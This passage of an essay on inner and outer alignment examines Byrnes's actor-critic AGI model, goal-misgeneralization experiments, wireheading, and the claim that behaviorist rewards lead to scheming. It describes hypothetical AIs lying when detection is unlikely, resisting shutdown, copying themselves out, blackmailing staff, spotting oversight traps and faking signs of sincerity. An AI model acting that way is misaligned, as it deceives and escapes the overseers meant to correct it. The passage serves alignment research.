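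Here the reward function itself contains the confusion that Demski corrected in Byrnes's post. The gateway has high value because of where it leads, and the programmer has coded that value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-part world, even a slight mixture of value and reward causes the failure if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

### From a small error to a dangerous goal

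Byrnes thinks small errors matter for two reasons. The first is *Goodhart's law*, the idea that people who optimize a measure of what they want get what it measures, at the expense of everything else they care about. In a story he repeats, a Soviet factory got a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. The second is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to avoid being shut down, gain money and influence, and copy themselves.

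In Byrnes's example, a programmer wants an AGI to do what she wants, which happens to be solving climate change. Credit assignment goes slightly wrong, and the AGI comes to value solving climate change as an end in itself. If she later decides to switch it off, an AGI with the intended goal would let her, but this one has a reason to stop her.

Byrnes thinks only some goals are dangerous, namely preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead, when there is time for extra power to be useful. He also thinks an AGI's motivation doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it includes wanting people to stay informed and able to turn it off.

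### What the experiments tested

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to show an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. They used simple video games and proximal policy optimization, which trains an actor and a critic. In *CoinRun*, the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

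Two of their other tests produced similar failures:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, in 102 trials.
- They rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

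They also examined the critic separately, which makes this study unusually relevant to Byrnes. They showed it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic was therefore predicting a large reward at the end wall even when there was no coin, so its learned value function did not match the reward function.

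The actor had a different problem. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, although the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. An agent of the kind Byrnes describes would have stopped there, because its value function determines which plans it keeps. In the agents tested, the critic only helps to train the actor, and it scores images of the present moment rather than imagined plans. The experiment therefore shows that a value function can learn the wrong thing, but not what happens when a planner relies on it.

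Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training greatly reduced the failure, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2 percent of training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to automate this by training agents on the mazes where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. They proved that an ideal version of the method prevents the failure. In experiments, the existing versions reduced it but did not always eliminate it. The method assumes that developers can create situations that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward function is right in those situations. Both assumptions are reasonable in games with coins and cheese, but they are much harder to satisfy when the situation is a real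 opportunity to escape from a laboratory.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal and 96 learned two in succession. The researchers then gave all 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes for each pair.

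The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and checked the scores against pairs they had held back. In about 90 percent of those pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did. Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the relevant features.

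That persistence fits Byrnes's point about ambiguity, but it doesn't show that early goals resist correction. In the second stage for these 108 agents, the maze contained only the new goal, so no agent lost reward by still valuing the old one. Brown and Young also measured only what the agents chose and didn't report what the agents' critics had learned. They used one type of network and one random seed for each agent. Their study is less direct evidence about a value function in Byrnes's sense than the older study, but it gives more reason to hope that developers could predict a learned goal from its training, at least in a simple setting.

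### Does Byrnes give generalization too little weight?

The agents in all these tests had stopped learning, whereas Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning. That expectation became important when a commenter on his reply to Silver and Sutton complained that he focused far too much on flaws in the reward function and far too little on how an agent generalizes from its rewards.

Byrnes answered that bad generalization usually corrects itself, as it did for the woman who turned off her jazz. He made two exceptions, for actions that can't be undone and for things the agent deliberately never tries, such as the addictive drug. Flaws in the reward function, by contrast, become more serious as agents improve. Nobody 100,000 years ago could have predicted ice cream or video games, but people eventually invented them, and they trigger innate rewards very effectively. A powerful AGI would be just as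 good at finding unexpected ways to earn reward.

The commenter replied that rewards can correct an agent only on questions the reward function responds to. The commenter's example was that a person's innate drives don't penalize them for concluding either that minds running on computers matter morally or that they don't. Byrnes disputed the example, since he thinks human social drives respond to thoughts, so that merely believing a program is suffering could trigger them. But he said he had gone back and forth on how much attention to give such subtle differences in values. His post had concentrated on AGIs that scheme to take over because he thought Silver and Sutton's proposal would not prevent even such scheming.

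His answer works well for mistakes like the one in CoinRun, which an agent that kept learning would probably unlearn after enough levels without a reward. It works less well for the plans that worry him most, because those fall under his exception for actions that can't be undone. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), an introduction to alignment that also assumes an actor and a critic, treats this problem as central and uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from training to a setting where an AI could take over.

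## Where does the division stop working?

Byrnes describes a case in which more inner alignment would make an AGI more dangerous, even though his definitions suggest that a designer should want as much of both kinds of alignment as possible.

### The wireheading dilemma

*Wireheading* is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Suppose an AGI can get a reward of 100 by designing a good solar cell, or a reward of a million by hacking into its Steering Subsystem and changing the number. If its value function predicts reward perfectly, it will rate the hack far above the solar cell, and the AGI will carry out the hack. If the value function instead rates the hack low, its prediction is wrong, which is what Byrnes means by inner misalignment.

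One possible response is to deny that the hacked number counts as reward. The programmer's original code might give hacking a low score, and a value function that agreed with that code would reject the plan. Ngo relied on this distinction when he put tampering in its own category. But the learning algorithm uses whatever signal it receives, so after one successful hack it would assign hacking a higher value.

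In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes avoids the difficulty by setting the two terms aside and judging each learning update. An update is good if it moves the value function closer to the designer's intention and bad if it moves it further away. An update that makes secretly hacking the Steering Subsystem more attractive improves the AGI's predictions, so Byrnes accepts that it increases inner alignment. He still calls it bad and wants to prevent it.

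This gives the right answer about the hack, but it doesn't give a programmer a way to recognize a bad update. If she could measure how far a value function was from her intentions, she could train the AGI on that measurement and would hardly need a separate reward function.

### When the better prediction is the worse motive

The same conflict can arise without any hacking. Suppose a lie adds 5 to the AGI's reward and getting caught subtracts 10, so a detected lie brings −5 overall. During training, the programmers catch every lie. One value function learns that lying is bad and predicts −5 for any lie. Another learns that getting caught is bad and also predicts −5, because so far every lie has been caught.

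The AGI then thinks of a lie with only a 1 percent chance of detection. The first value function still predicts −5. The second predicts 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.9, which is the average reward for such a lie. The second is therefore better inner-aligned by Byrnes's definition, although almost any designer would prefer the first. The problem is in the reward function, which gives positive reward for undetected lies.

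Byrnes lists this pair of motives as an example of ambiguous rewards, one of the challenges to inner alignment. This classification fits while the programmers catch every lie, because the rewards can't distinguish the two motives. Once some lies go unnoticed, the rewards favor the wrong one. A harsher penalty would help only to a point. A penalty above 500 would make this lie unprofitable, but a lie with a 0.1 percent chance of detection would require a penalty above 5,000.

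### Why Byrnes expects scheming

Byrnes thinks nearly every reward function in the research literature has this weakness. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behavior and refused to discuss thoughts. Examples include rewards for winning at chess, rewards for balancing a pole, and the rewards in ordinary chatbot training, where a model scores the text of an answer.

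In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a powerful AGI trained on such rewards will eventually *scheme*. By this he means that it will act cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something equally bad. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Overseers can't catch every violation, especially in borderline cases, so the AGI sometimes earns reward by breaking a rule unnoticed.
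2. The rewards therefore support "follow the rules" only some of the time, but they always support "follow the rules unless you can get away with it". The value function moves toward the second.
3. The AGI generalizes from small evasions to large ones. A copy of itself on the internet, with money and computers, could help it earn almost any reward. It could run extra experiments for a scientific paper, for example, or blackmail the laboratory's staff into raising the reward.

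Programmers could set traps, offering the AGI fake chances to escape and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes thinks this would teach it to recognize traps. A prisoner punished harshly for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would do so if a riot left the gates open and the guards dead. Byrnes recommends using traps to check an AGI's motives, but he doesn't expect them to make those motives good.

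One commenter objected that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AGI couldn't systematically exploit them, and that AI assistants could help people monitor it. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the AGI would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it. For example, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep him out of a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to go, they would have to keep him from ever enjoying heights.

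The objection also bears on what the AGI wants. In the example with the lies, lying brings a net reward on average only if the chance of detection is below 50 percent. If assistants caught most lies and the AGI couldn't tell which ones were safe, nothing would train its value function to favor lying. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the AGI being able to tell when lying is safe. He expects a very capable AGI to manage this, but he concedes that good assistants might keep it from moving far from small evasions toward large ones.

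### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes puts his hope in *non-behaviorist* rewards, which also depend on what the agent is thinking. Being non-behaviorist doesn't make a reward safe. A curiosity reward, for example, is non-behaviorist, and he thinks it makes the problem worse. A more promising version would use *interpretability* (methods for working out what is happening inside a learned system) to examine the planner's thoughts and adjust the reward accordingly.

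The line between inner and outer alignment is hard to draw when the reward function has access to the AGI's thoughts. In a comment on the series, Byrnes described outer misalignment as the AGI doing the wrong thing and getting a reward anyway, and inner misalignment as the AGI doing the right thing for the wrong reason and getting a reward. Suppose an AGI reports a mistake in its data only because it suspects that the programmer has already found it. A behaviorist reward function, which depends only on outward behavior, can't distinguish this from an honest report. Rewarding the report is therefore not a fault in the reward function, and the bad motive is an inner failure. A reward function with access to thoughts could have penalized the motive, so if it rewards the report anyway, the failure is also a fault in the reward function.

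Some of the reward may be learned. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who sees a big spider and then closes their eyes. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider that the person believes is nearby. If only the innate detector triggered a penalty, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor also recognizes the *thought* of a nearby spider and triggers a real penalty. Inner alignment would then mean matching a learned value function to a partly learned reward, and outer alignment would no longer depend only on code that people wrote.

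Byrnes says in the same post that his definitions assume behaviorist rewards and become less useful without them. He also thinks behaviorist rewards are hopeless for AGI, so the definitions are most useful for designs he wants people to avoid.

The argument about scheming may also apply to non-behaviorist rewards. A commenter pointed out that an AGI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to lie without getting caught. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument certainly applies to some non-behaviorist rewards, such as curiosity, and that he still had to work out how far it applies to others.

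### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025) describes these failures another way. Updates to the value function keep bringing an AGI's desires closer to its reward function, including that function's flaws. For example, if the reward includes human feedback, the AGI may come to favor kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback.

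Programmers could therefore stop updating the desires, at least in some situations. Suppose they froze the value function that predicts −5 for every lie. Its prediction would be wrong for every lie that nobody noticed, and no later reward would correct it. The AGI would be permanently inner-misaligned because its programmers had chosen to leave it that way.

Byrnes thinks human compassion relies on something similar. In his account, people learn to recognize other people's feelings mainly when someone is physically present, because innate detectors for things like faces and voices switch that learning on. When nobody is there, the learned response still works but doesn't update, so someone who profits by cheating an absent friend doesn't gradually unlearn their concern for that friend.

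Freezing an AGI's desires only helps if they are good at the time. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates after a fixed period would work, because he expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead people". Getting caught has an immediate effect because it annoys the other person. He thinks any useful method would have to block some updates and allow others.

A frozen desire can also go wrong as the AGI learns more. Suppose programmers find the concept "human flourishing" in the world-model, give it a very high value, and protect that value from change. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and a new technology might fit some of them well and others badly. A person unsure about the technology can imagine it from different angles and use their innate drives to see how they feel about it. An AGI without those drives would have to extend the concept some other way,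 and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant.

A reader replied that language models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, but he doesn't expect AGI to learn by imitation as they do. His worry is therefore hard to test on current systems.

Another reader preferred this account to the division into inner and outer alignment, but warned that "too much" and "too little" suggest a safe amount in between. An AGI could have both problems at once, for example if it had learned to exploit a flaw in its reward function while protecting an earlier mistaken desire from correction.

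### Does reward have to express the goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the division leads people to work on the wrong task. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want and then building an AI that cares only about that objective. He suspects that either step alone could be harder than the whole alignment problem.

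Turner argues that reward is a tool for shaping an agent and doesn't have to describe the result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws aren't the trainer's goal, but the treat moves the dog toward standing.

Turner also thinks an agent that cares about an evaluation will look for mistakes in it. If programmers want diamonds but train an AI to care about a score for making them, the AI has a reason to find plans that score well without producing any diamonds. He would try to make the AI care about diamonds directly. He accepts that rewarding the desired outcome works well in chess, where a simple program can check who has won.

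Byrnes endorses the title of Turner's essay and agrees that people shouldn't look for two separate solutions. But he still wants the reward function to match the designer's wishes about the AGI's outward behavior. He thinks that if it already gives reward exactly when the AGI does what the designer wants, making it sometimes reward other behavior would only make things worse.

The dog is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The early treats reward something the trainer doesn't ultimately want, but the trainer stops giving them once the dog can do more. An agent that kept earning reward for an intermediate step might never go further, like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example that stayed in the gateway. Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning, so he has to worry about the rewards it will receive long after its early training.

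Turner points out that a superintelligent AI could turn off its own learning, so later rewards might not matter. He concludes that researchers should focus on the values that form early. Byrnes also expects an AGI to want to protect its desires, but this worries him because the desires the AGI locks in may depend on accidents of training. He is pessimistic about choosing rewards and experiences in the hope that an AGI grows up with one particular goal, noting that many human adults try to take care of their children but many don't.

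Turner's most direct challenge to inner alignment comes from human values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is trying to save his friends, not to set off his own reward circuits. He acts on values that past rewards gave him. Turner therefore calls human values inner alignment failures, and says that anyone who tries to eliminate such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

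Byrnes's account of social drives makes the soldier a less clear case. He thinks people get a small reward just from imagining that their friends would admire them, so the soldier's innate drives may support the choice when he makes it. But Turner's broader point doesn't depend on the soldier. In Byrnes's own example of the addictive drug, a person does well by *not* wanting what their reward function would score highly.

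### Can the planner have aims of its own?

Neither of Byrnes's definitions covers whether the planner pursues what the value function rates highly. In a discussion with Byrnes, a commenter pointed out that training might fail to produce a planner that does. Both alignment conditions could then hold while the agent pursued something else.

The CoinRun agents that walked through the end wall had a gap of this kind. In Byrnes's agent, the value function can reject a thought, but the planner still determines which thoughts come up. Suppose an accurate value function would rate three plans 9, 6 and 2. If the planner never proposes the first, the agent will choose the plan rated 6. A planner that consistently left out plans of a certain kind could steer the agent without overriding the value function.

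Earlier in that discussion, Byrnes had set aside more exotic failures, such as a mesa-optimizer inside the world-model. He considered the central failure to be one in which every part does its normal job and the system still produces a plan to kill people. The commenter agreed that bad rewards were probably the first problem to address, but did not think it exotic for a planner to learn its job imperfectly. The commenter seems right, since Byrnes's planner is also learned. A full account of such an agent needs a third comparison, separate from inner and outer alignment.

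### Approaches that cut across both layers

Byrnes calls the division "an excellent starting point", but he wants methods that connect the designer's intentions directly to the AGI's goals. His main example is interpretability. A programmer who could find the right concept in the world-model and edit its value wouldn't need to express the goal in a reward function and then hope that the AGI learned it.

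A corrigible motivation would also help with both layers, because people could still fix a mistake whether it came from the reward function or from learning. Byrnes has sketched an AGI that gives each plan one score for making paperclips and another for keeping humans in control, then combines the two. The second score has to cover the whole course of the plan, because otherwise the AGI could take power from people and give it back at the end.

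Combining scores may not be enough to protect people. Suppose the AGI averages each plan's scores for paperclips and human control. A plan that scores 6 and 9 averages 7.5, which beats a plan that scores 9 and 1. But if the planner later finds a plan that scores 30 and 1, that plan averages 15.5, and the AGI chooses it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses the related danger that an AGI's desires about future outcomes will eventually overwhelm desires such as being honest and helpful.

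Byrnes also warns against relying on interpretability. In a passage added to the second post of his series for the 2026 revision, he says that people might never understand some of what an AGI has learned. A charismatic salesperson, for instance, uses thousands of habits that are hard to put into words. Even if people could understand any single entry in the world-model with careful study, there would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check them might lose to a more careless competitor that ran its own at full speed. Byrnes still supports interpretability research and would use it as one part of a plan.
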